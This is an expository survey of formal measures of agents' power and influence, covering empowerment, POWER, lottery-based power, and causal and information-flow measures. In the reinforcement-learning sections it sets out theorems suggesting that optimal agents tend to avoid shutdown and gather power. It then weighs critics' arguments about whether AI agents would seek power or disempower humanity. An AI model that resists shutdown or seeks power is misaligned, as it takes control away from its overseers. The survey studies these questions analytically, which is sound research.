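With continuous quantities such as position or speed, the modeller also has to choose how much noise to include. Without noise, any two different actions normally lead to slightly different states, so empowerment would always be at its maximum, as Jung and colleagues explain. They add a little random noise, which sets how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, do the same and also limit the strength of the actions. With one action variable and one reading, their formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the variance that the actions can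 produce in the reading divided by the variance of the noise. If r is 15, empowerment is 2 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises r to 60 and empowerment to nearly 3 bits, although the agent can't move anything further than before.

Other agents can also add noise. Shah and colleagues treat those agents' actions as interference on the channel, so an agent's empowerment falls when others unpredictably affect the same outcome.

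### Potential and effective empowerment

By 2026 many researchers were using "empowerment" for two different quantities. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish them with the example of a hiker on a mountain. *Potential empowerment*, the original quantity, is the most control the hiker could have from a given place. It is high at a peak where many trails begin. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular repertoire of behaviours, or *skills*, achieves from that place. If four trails lead to four different valleys and the hiker has learned only two of the trails, potential empowerment is 2 bits and effective empowerment is 1 bit.

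Effective empowerment describes skills that the agent actually has, and it is a lower bound on potential empowerment. It does not record what the agent has done, because the calculation assumes that the agent uses all its skills equally often.

Klyubin and colleagues noticed in 2005 that the most empowered cells of their maze tended to be those with the shortest average distance to all other cells. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a general connection between empowerment and centrality, with distance measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the penalty in bits for forecasting one distribution when outcomes follow another. Potential empowerment is the penalty for an observer who makes the best possible single forecast of where the agent will end up, when the agent then picks the behaviour that makes the penalty largest. For an agent that can reach any of four cells, the best forecast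 gives each cell 25%, and the penalty is 2 bits whichever cell the agent chooses.

The most central place still depends on the horizon, which the paper sets with a discount factor. In a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door, the most empowered places were the doorway and the middle of each room at a discount factor of 0.5, but only the doorway at 0.95.

In the same paper, Ji and colleagues examine whether an empowered agent is well placed to earn rewards it doesn't yet know about. Suppose the agent learns its skills, and then each state receives a random reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The agent picks the skill that best suits those rewards. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states, the agent's expected reward is at least about half of the mutual information, in nats, between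 its skills and its future states.

This is a guaranteed minimum, so the more empowered of two agents won't necessarily get more reward. Suppose one agent can reach either of two end states with certainty, while another can aim for any of three and reaches its target 80% of the time, landing in each of the others 10% of the time. Their empowerments are 1 bit and 0.66 bits. If the reward in each end state is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the less empowered agent has an expected reward of 0.59, slightly higher than the other's 0.56, because it has more states to choose from.

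Ji and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails in two cases. First, in a continuous world, an agent may have any number of skills that lead to distinguishable places within a tiny region. Its empowerment is then unlimited, but any reward that varies smoothly is almost the same throughout the region. Second, rewards may depend mainly on things the agent can't control, no matter how many other things it can control. These cases make it hard to treat empowerment as a general proxy for usefulness, which was one of the original hopes for it.

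### Building an agent that maximizes empowerment

We can calculate a system's empowerment without knowing whether the system seeks it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment is a property of a state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions. An agent can't maximize it, since it is already a maximum. Researchers use "empowerment maximization" to mean training a policy to visit states where the capacity is high and to use that capacity. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical controller as a loop that estimates the capacity and then, in a separate step, acts in the direction that increases it.

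*Keep Your Options Open* gives an example with a pole hinged to a cart. The controller can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Before each push, it computes the empowerment of the two possible next states over ten further pushes, with the pole's angle as the sensor reading, and chooses the push that leads to the state with higher empowerment. The pole stays upright, although nobody gave the controller that task. Once the pole leans too far, every sequence of pushes ends with it lying on the cart, so empowerment drops to zero. Empowerment at any given angle is the same whether this controller, a random one or none is running.

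An agent can also work to increase another agent's empowerment. Shah and colleagues simulated "egoistic" agents, which maximize their own empowerment, and "altruistic" ones, which maximize another agent's. When they joined two egoistic agents by a tendon, the agents cooperated if their strengths were similar, but one came to dominate if their strengths were unequal.

Until recently, such experiments used small worlds, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, avoid listing sequences by training two policies together. One learns a set of skills, and a classifier tries to identify which skill is running from its starting state and a later state. The easier the skills are to identify, the more information they carry, so the classifier's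 success gives an approximate lower bound on potential empowerment. The other policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go to places where many distinguishable skills are available.

The researchers tested the method in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements in each run. The best earlier method that explored without external rewards had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected materials, made tools and avoided or killed zombies, and early in training it built a crude house out of plants and crafting tables.

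The researchers chose which kind of control the agent would pursue. They defined its empowerment over its inventory alone, partly because an agent empowered over its own health might practise lowering that health. This choice directs the agent towards gathering and making things, which the game also rewards with achievements, so it probably explains some of the result.

The effect of such choices is clearer in a simulated arena with a four-legged robot and a ball. When the researchers defined empowerment over all 42 variables, including the robot's joints, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they counted only the ball's position, the robot walked to the ball, and its skills consisted of kicking it in different directions. With two older methods, the robot barely moved in the 42-variable version.

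A high estimate does not prove that an agent has meaningful control. In one variant of the method, the classifier learned to detect tiny movements of the robot, and the estimated information rose without any interesting behaviour. So the researchers also tracked outside measures, such as the robot's distance from the ball.

### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment does not depend on how large a change is. If an app can either leave commutes alone or lengthen them all by one second, and can reliably detect the difference, its empowerment is 1 bit. An app that can add an hour instead of a second also has an empowerment of 1 bit. Performative power, measured on commuting time, is one second for the first app and one hour for the second.

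Empowerment also treats every distinguishable outcome as equally important. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove an inequality linking empowerment to the attainment of goals, and show that an assistant trained to maximize a person's empowerment can choose the wrong interface for them. Suppose one interface lets a passenger choose which of two stations a taxi goes to, while another offers a thousand colours for the cabin lights but always sends the taxi to the same station. The choice of colours gives the passenger about 10 bits of empowerment and the choice of stations gives 1 bit, even if the passenger only wants to catch a train.

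The definition of empowerment doesn't include the goals of the agent or of anyone it affects. Oberman counts this as an advantage in one respect, because the measure needs no assumptions about what people are likely to want. But it also means that a loss in bits doesn't show what people can still achieve by their own standards, so Oberman uses empowerment only as a check when measuring how much power people lose to an adviser.

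## Option-based power in reinforcement learning

Empowerment ranks the taxi with a thousand light colours above the one with a choice of two stations because it only counts options. POWER instead measures how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many goals it might have.

### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER as

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

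Here s is a state and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions. V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy can collect under R starting from s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in its current state. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every later step would collect a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

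The simplest case is an agent that can move in one step to any of k absorbing states, which are states it can never leave. If it picks state i, it receives R(s) now and R_i at every later step. Its optimal value is R(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × max(R₁, …, R_k), so POWER is the average of the largest of the k rewards. Suppose each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The chance that all k draws are below x is x^k, and the average of the largest is

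∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1).

| Absorbing states within reach | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |

Unlike empowerment, POWER levels off, because someone who can already pick the best of ten things gains little from an eleventh.

POWER also reflects combinations of choices that empowerment can miss. Suppose a driver stops at one of two cafés and then settles for good at one of two beaches. In the first town, each café's road leads to a different beach. In the second, the driver can reach either beach from either café. In both towns, empowerment over the driver's location is 1 bit after either one or two steps. With γ = 0.5 and independent uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second, where the driver can always have both the better café and the better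 beach. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER over empowerment, though they accept that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might also distinguish them.

If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. POWER with a long horizon is therefore nearly the same everywhere in a maze without traps, just as 100-step empowerment is. Large differences in POWER come from moves the agent can't undo.

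### Control or luck

To compute POWER, an investigator has to choose D. If every combination of station and light colour has its own independent uniform reward, the taxi passenger has a POWER of 0.999 when choosing among the thousand colours and 0.67 when choosing between the two stations. If rewards depend only on the station, the colour choice gives 0.5 and the station choice still gives 0.67. POWER can therefore avoid empowerment's mistake about the taxi only if the investigator already knows that passengers care about stations. Oberman rejects the averaging when measuring a person's power, arguing that the person has one set of preferences and not a distribution over them.

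Oberman also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. A measure of power should track whether an agent can change outcomes, not how good the outcomes within its reach are. Suppose a road leads to a single town where the agent must stay, and the town has a reward of 0.9 under every reward function in D. The agent has no choices, but its POWER is 0.9. At a fork between two towns with independent uniform rewards, its POWER is only 0.67. In an extreme case that Turner and colleagues themselves mention, D rewards only being shut down, so an agent that can never act again has the highest possible POWER. Performative power avoids this problem because its definition doesn't include reward.

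One way to separate the two is to subtract the reward the agent could expect if it had to commit to a policy before learning its reward function. The road to the single town then scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the fork scores 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. When every state's reward has the same mean, as in the table above, the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The complaint therefore matters when D gives some states a higher mean reward than others, as a realistic distribution of goals probably would.

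### What holds for most reward functions

Since POWER depends so much on D, Turner and colleagues looked for results that hold for any D. Suppose an agent can turn left, into an absorbing state a, or right, to a junction from which it can go to b or c and stay there. Its objective is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 to a, b and c. Turning right is optimal in four of them and turning left in two.

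An *orbit* is the set of reward functions produced by shuffling the same rewards among the states. A claim such as "right is better than left" holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly better as make left strictly better. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, so the same definition applies to claims about POWER.

The proof pairs each reward function in an orbit that favours left with one that favours right. If left is strictly better, a has a higher reward than b and c, so swapping the rewards of a and b makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so no two share a partner. The reward functions that favour left therefore can't be a majority of the orbit.

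"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech because it allows a tie. It also counts every reward function in an orbit equally, although designers may be much more likely to give an agent some than others.

The argument works only if the environment has a particular symmetry. When comparing two states, it must be possible to swap some pairs of states in the environment so that every future worth choosing from the second is also available from the first. Turner and colleagues prove that the first state then has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at any discount rate. To show that an action leading to more options tends to be optimal, they also require that the agent can enter the regions reached by the two actions being compared only through those actions.

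The theorem strictly requires copies to match step by step. In the example, the agent reaches a in one step but needs two to reach b, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that discounts the future. Another theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, for which the number of steps to a destination doesn't matter. It compares the states or loops where an agent could stay forever. For most reward functions, the agent ends up in the larger of two sets, as long as that set contains a copy of the smaller one and neither set shares states with the other loops worth choosing.

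Researchers often model shutdown as a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent has at least two other states where it could stay. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, but a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other endings. Turning away is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own scoring.

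These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They depend on a symmetry that irregular randomness can break. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

### Having POWER and seeking it

A state's POWER depends only on the environment, the discount factor and D, not on what the agent in that state wants. Turner and colleagues define an action as *seeking* more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so an agent can seek POWER unintentionally while pursuing something else.

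An optimal agent often has reason to choose a state with lower POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The same numbers apply to a driver choosing between two roads. The road north leads to a viewpoint, where the driver can stay permanently or continue to a fork with a road to each of two beaches. The road north-east leads straight to the fork. For a patient driver, the viewpoint has a POWER of 3/4 because it leaves three places to end up, and the fork has 2/3 because it leaves two. But the viewpoint is worth visiting only if it is the best of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise, the driver loses a day at the beach by going there first.

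POWER also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. It seems wrong to say that a lottery ticket buyer has the power to win just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. For example, suppose an agent can reach five absorbing states with independent uniform rewards. If it knows nothing about its surroundings and acts at random, this version gives 1/2. If it knows how to reach three of the states, the value is 3/4, and if it knows how to reach all five, the value is 5/6, which is its full POWER.

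The difference can change where an agent should go to gain power. In Turner and colleagues' example, one room has two exits that are easy to find. Another has three, but two of them each open for only one action out of an enormous number. The second room has more POWER, but an agent that has just begun to explore can do more in the first.

### Power as a set of lotteries

POWER is defined using discounted sums of rewards, which some agents may not maximize. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finite decision trees instead. A strategy for a tree produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent's power at a point in the tree is the set of lotteries it can still bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility and can assign any utilities to the outcomes.

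Tarsney asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose, while assuming as little as possible about how they are generated. He assumes that shuffling the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then proves results about how such an agent chooses between two positions, A and B, under four definitions of A having more power than B.

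| A has more power than B if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others (inclusion) | is more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries lie inside A's set, with room in every direction (interiority) | chooses A with probability 1 |
| inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes (permuted inclusion) | is at least as likely to choose A |
| interiority holds after relabelling outcomes (permuted interiority) | is more likely to choose A |

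Suppose one ticket is valid for towns 1 and 2 and another for towns 1, 2 and 3. The second ticket has more power by inclusion, the partial order that POWER and empowerment both respect. An agent with a favourite town strictly prefers the second ticket if its favourite is town 3, which has probability one third. Otherwise it is indifferent and, as Tarsney assumes, picks between the tickets at random. It therefore takes the second ticket two thirds of the time.

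Interiority is more demanding. Suppose a lottery sends the agent to each of three towns with probability 1/3, and a better position lets it shift a few percentage points of probability from any town to any other. Whatever the agent wants, it can use this to improve its prospects, so it always chooses the better position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can give an agent roughly this advantage.

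Permuted inclusion allows comparisons between entirely different outcomes, but the choice it ranks as having more power is not always more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down has more power, since exchanging the labels 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and one with the opposite preference goes down, so each choice has a probability of one half.

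Many positions remain unranked under all four definitions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would be adequate. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In position A, it can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/12.

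| | Position A: rule one out | Position B: favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform utilities, on average | 0.55 | 0.57 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A to guard against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can predict which position an agent with random goals will prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

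The last row shows the POWER of the two positions if the outcomes are absorbing states with independent uniform rewards. POWER ranks B slightly higher, but it would rank A higher if D put most of its weight on reward functions that are easy to satisfy. POWER can rank every pair of states only because someone has chosen D.

### From useful power to the pursuit of power

These theorems are part of a debate over *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

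Thorstad challenged the theorems directly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that agents have several goals at once. For example, money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue power. It shows even less about whether the agent would go so far as to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophic risk requires.

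Turner and colleagues prove results about what optimal agents choose, not only about what would be useful to them. But they do so by counting shuffled reward functions, and Thorstad doubts that this count predicts anything. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, 18 make one of the crimes the best choice. That doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than others for an AI agent.

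The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland, so designers could make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer matters, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

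Gallow finds that even a bias towards having more options need not lead an agent to protect its own survival. If an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine later ones, and the values of all ten are independent draws from the same distribution, it waits 90% of the time. But suppose it can instead choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Many plans begin with roulette and only one takes the safe option immediately, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play.

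A defender of the theorems can reply that the theory still covers an agent with several goals, because an expected-utility maximizer's utility function already combines everything it cares about, including any scruples about robbery. On this view, the bank is one of the many cases that Tarsney's inclusion relation leaves unranked, because a robber can afford more afterwards but can no longer have a future with a clean conscience.

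The reply is strongest for what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position offers higher expected utility than absolute power, whether the agent is easy or hard to please, so the gaps in the ranking don't matter here. Expected utility also varies continuously with the available lotteries, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do almost as well.

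Even then, whether an agent tries to gain such power depends on its chance of success, its alternatives and the harm involved. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a life without power is worth 0.6. It should make the attempt only if the chance of success is above 60%. If it also subtracts 0.5 for the harm done in taking power, even guaranteed success is worth only 0.5, so it should not try. Tarsney accepts that good alternatives or serious drawbacks can outweigh the attraction of power. He also thinks his results would predict little in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

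The reply therefore answers the point about several goals, but it leaves open how likely an agent is to have goals that make the trade-off acceptable. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying enough. That standard is reasonable, but his theorems give such probabilities only for randomly generated goals, and he doesn't argue that real AI agents' goals will be close to random.

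More power for one agent does not always mean less for others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them proposed a topping, the rest would accept it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they have no theorem about when seeking POWER reduces the POWER of others.

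## Causal influence in structural models

Statisticians ask how much one variable affects another, whether or not the cause is an agent. This question is more general than the ones behind POWER and empowerment.

### A forecast, a choice and a jam

A *structural causal model* has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and a chance input, and a probability distribution over the chance inputs. Suppose an app's forecast names road A or road B each morning with equal probability. A driver then picks a road and either meets congestion or doesn't. In the model's graph, arrows run from the forecast to the driver's choice and from the choice to congestion. A third arrow runs directly from the forecast to congestion, because the forecast also leads other drivers to take the named road.

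The chance inputs stand for everything outside the model, such as the driver's mood or an accident. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires these inputs to be independent of one another, so if rain affects both the forecast and the driver, it has to become a variable of its own. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a forecast that responds to yesterday's jams is a different variable from the forecast that caused them.

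Suppose the driver takes the named road 80% of the time, and the chance of congestion is 60% on the named road and 10% on the other. On mornings when the driver chooses road A, that road is congested half of the time. An intervention that puts the driver on road A replaces the driver's function with the constant "A" and leaves the other functions alone. The app then names road A only half of the time, and the chance of congestion there falls to 35%. The two figures differ because the driver and the crowd normally follow the same forecast.

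### Average causal effect

Written with interventions, the average causal effect on Y of a cause X with two settings is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, this is a difference in probability, and it equals Dahl's M provided that his two probabilities describe interventions. In the example, naming road A instead of road B raises the driver's chance of taking road A by 0.6. The forecast's average effect on congestion is zero because the driver is equally likely to meet a jam whichever road the app names.

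Hardt and colleagues note that the expression inside the supremum of performative power generalizes the average treatment effect, which is another name for this quantity. If participants' data are numbers and the distance is the absolute difference, the expression is the average of |z_f(u) − z(u)|. Removing the bars leaves the change in the population's mean, which is the average causal effect of replacing the current system with f. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so

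|average causal effect of f| ≤ average distance moved under f ≤ P.

The first two are equal if f moves everyone it affects in the same direction. An ordinary randomized experiment therefore gives a lower bound on performative power, though possibly a loose one. The distance can also be used for data such as routes, which have no mean.

However, the average distance depends on facts that an experiment may not reveal. Suppose that in one town, half of the drivers always follow the app and the other half always do the opposite, while in a second town, every driver ignores the app and chooses a road by tossing a coin. In both towns, half of the cars take each road whatever the app forecasts, but changing the forecast changes every driver's road in the first town and has no effect in the second.

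LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, meet the same problem when they flip cells in simulated worlds. If a cell's state combines the flip with unseen fair noise, the state carries no information about the flip, even though the flip changes the state whenever the noise is held fixed. Similarly, a researcher can't tell the two towns apart by counting cars alone, but can by following the same drivers over several mornings, as long as their habits last.

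### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, wanted to trace where information goes in a complex system. They start from the way hydrologists put dye in a river and look for it downstream, which works because the river doesn't normally contain the dye. Likewise, information that a researcher injects at one point can reach another only by a causal route, whereas two parts of a system may share information only because of a common past.

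The comparison with water breaks down because flows of information don't add up. A little dye reveals a river's ordinary current, but a little injected noise doesn't reveal how much information an undisturbed system carries. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow from the probabilities that interventions would produce:

I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

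The fraction compares the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x with the average distribution over all settings of X. The formula would be mutual information if it used ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions. The wet-morning forecasts that nobody reads have positive mutual information with traffic but zero *information flow* to it.

A researcher can also hold other variables fixed by intervention, which Ay and Polani call imposing them, and this can create a flow where there was none. In the three-variable model, the flow from forecast to congestion is zero when nothing is imposed. If the researcher imposes the driver's road, the flow rises to about 0.21 bits, because a driver who has to use road A is much more likely to run into a jam when the app names road A.

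Ay and Polani prove that if the flow is positive, a chain of arrows leads from the cause to the effect without passing through any imposed variable. The converse is false, since two chains lead from forecast to congestion even though the flow is zero when nothing is imposed.

### Arrow strength

Janzing and colleagues measure a single arrow by cutting it. They think of the arrow as a wire that carries the value of X to Y. Cutting the wire leaves an open end, which they feed with values drawn independently from X's own distribution. If Z stands for Y's other causes, the distribution after the cut is

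P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z).

The *arrow strength* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution P to P_cut. It measures how much worse predictions are if they treat the arrow as cut.

Janzing and colleagues use a vaccine to illustrate what cutting an arrow means. Older people ask for the vaccine more often, and it works less well for them. To cut the arrow from vaccination to infection, an experimenter gives out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or whether they wanted the vaccine. In the traffic model, cutting the arrow from forecast to congestion means showing the crowd a forecast from a randomly chosen morning, while the driver still sees today's. The strength of that arrow is about 0.20 bits.

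The measure meets five postulates, which Janzing and colleagues consider natural but don't demand of every reasonable measure.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Causal Markov condition | If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them is still a valid description of the data |
| Mutual information | If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength is the mutual information of X and Y |
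| Locality | Strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes |
| Quantitative Markov condition | Strength is at least the mutual information of X and Y given Y's other causes |
| Heredity | If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it |

The average causal effect can be zero even when the Markov condition requires an arrow. In the earlier example of the town of followers and contrarians, the type of driver can be added to the graph as a variable. The forecast has no average effect on the choice of road, but an arrow from the forecast to the choice, with a strength of 1 bit, is still needed to represent how each type responds to the forecast.

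Information flow with nothing imposed is also zero here, though it becomes 1 bit if the researcher imposes the driver's type. But imposing other causes can hide influence too. Suppose the app names road A on wet mornings and road B on dry ones. If the researcher imposes the weather, that also determines the forecast, so the flow from forecast to choice is zero even if every driver takes the road the app names. Janzing and colleagues conclude that neither version of information flow gives sensible answers in every graph.

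Arrow strength also depends on how the modeller sets up the graph. If the modeller leaves the driver's type among the chance inputs, the graph contains only forecast → choice. Forecast and choice then share no information, and the arrow's strength drops from 1 bit to zero. The average distance in performative power doesn't change, because it compares the same driver's choices under different forecasts.

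Arrow strength is also unsuitable for measuring a total effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a birth control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would make no difference to the risk. But each arrow would still have positive strength, and by heredity so would the whole set. Someone simplifying a diagram needs to keep those arrows, but the total effect is usually what matters when asking how far an operator can move people.

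### Transfer entropy measures prediction

*Transfer entropy*, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is a popular measure of influence between two series of observations. It is the amount by which the past of X improves a prediction of Y's next value for someone who already knows Y's past:

I(past of X ; next value of Y | past of Y).

This formula includes no intervention. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) places transfer entropy in a tradition of judging influence by whether knowing one system helps to forecast another, rather than by disturbing a system to see what happens, as an experimenter would.

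Transfer entropy and information flow disagree in an example from Ay and Polani, adapted here to two traffic apps. Each app names one road a day, and they always start with different roads. In one version, each app copies what the other named the day before. In the other, each app alternates between the roads regardless of what the other names. Both versions produce the same record, in which one app names A, B, A, B and the other B, A, B, A, so no amount of passive data could distinguish them. The transfer entropy is zero in both, because each app's own past already predicts its next message. The information flow is 1 bit if the apps copy each other and zero if they don't.

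Transfer entropy can also suggest influence where there is none. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compares two simulated molecular systems in which information appears to pass from one variable to another but not back. The systems respond differently to interventions, so one-way transfer doesn't prove a causal link, although it is necessary for one.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, recommend first using information flow to find the actual causes, then transfer entropy to describe how much each cause adds to the information already in the target's past. This is hard to do without experiments. *Directed Information* (2026) describes an alternative for observational data. An analyst looks for a set of recorded variables that accounts for all the common causes, then adjusts for those variables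 and measures the strength of the remaining links. The result depends on whether the recorded variables include such a set.

### Influence exerted and influence available

Information flow and arrow strength both use the distribution of the cause as it actually occurs. In Schamberg and colleagues' lottery example, winning has a very large average causal effect on a person's spending. But the mutual information between winning and spending, which measures the lottery's effect on spending across the population, can't exceed the entropy of winning, which is almost zero because almost nobody wins.

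The same gap appears when an app names road A on 99% of mornings. If drivers still follow it 80% of the time, the information flow from forecast to choice is about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.28 bits when the app names each road equally often.

The measures differ mainly in whether they use the observed distribution of the cause, which describes *influence exerted*, or maximize over interventions, as channel capacity does, which describes *influence available*.

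| Measure | Settings of the cause | Influence measured |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow, arrow strength | As often as they actually occur | Exerted |
| Average causal effect | Two that the investigator picks | Depends on the two settings |
| Effective information | All equally often | Available, for an even mix |
| Empowerment | The mix that carries most information | Available |
| Performative power | The one action with the largest average effect | Available |

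*Effective information* is mutual information after an intervention that makes every setting of the cause equally likely, as *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) explains. It doesn't depend on habits, but it can understate available influence when many settings have the same effect, as with the agent that had 99 duplicate actions and one distinct action. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) extends the measure to causes that work only in combination. For followers and contrarians, neither the forecast nor the driver's type has any effective information about the road on its own, but together they have 1 bit.

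Janzing and colleagues prefer exerted influence because available influence can depend on settings that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason for a scientist describing a system, but a regulator may prefer available influence because an action the platform has never taken could be the most important one to consider.

Either choice can look absurd in the wrong setting. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, imagine a discussion of what determines a bank's revenue. The driver of the money transporter could steal the cash and so has much available influence, but nobody would list the driver as a factor unless such thefts were reasonably likely.

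The 2021 paper also separates what a variable adds from what it passes on. If train A's delay makes train B late, and B's delay makes train C late, the *intrinsic contribution* of B is only the delay that B adds to the delay from A. By this standard, an app that relays a road agency's closure notices word for word makes no intrinsic contribution to traffic, though it could still influence traffic considerably by altering the notices.

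"Exerted" has a narrower meaning for these information measures than in ordinary speech. An app that recommends road A every day has zero information flow, yet thousands of drivers may have moved to road A when the app launched. The average causal effect of the app compared with no app would include that shift. Zero information flow therefore can't show that an operator has had no effect on people's behavior.

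Measuring influence in bits also doesn't show whether the influence serves any purpose. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results at regulating a variable. For example, a thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room and cools a cold one, transmits as much information as one that works.

### Incentives in causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues represent purpose by adding two kinds of node to a causal graph, which makes it a *causal influence diagram*. A *decision node* has no function until an agent chooses a policy for it. A *utility node* is a number that the agent tries to maximize. In their example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the number of clicks, which is the utility.

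In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) set two conditions for an agent to have a reason to change a variable, such as a user's opinions. The agent must be able to gain from the change, and its decision must be able to cause it. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but if no move can bring that about, the possible gain has no effect on how it plays.

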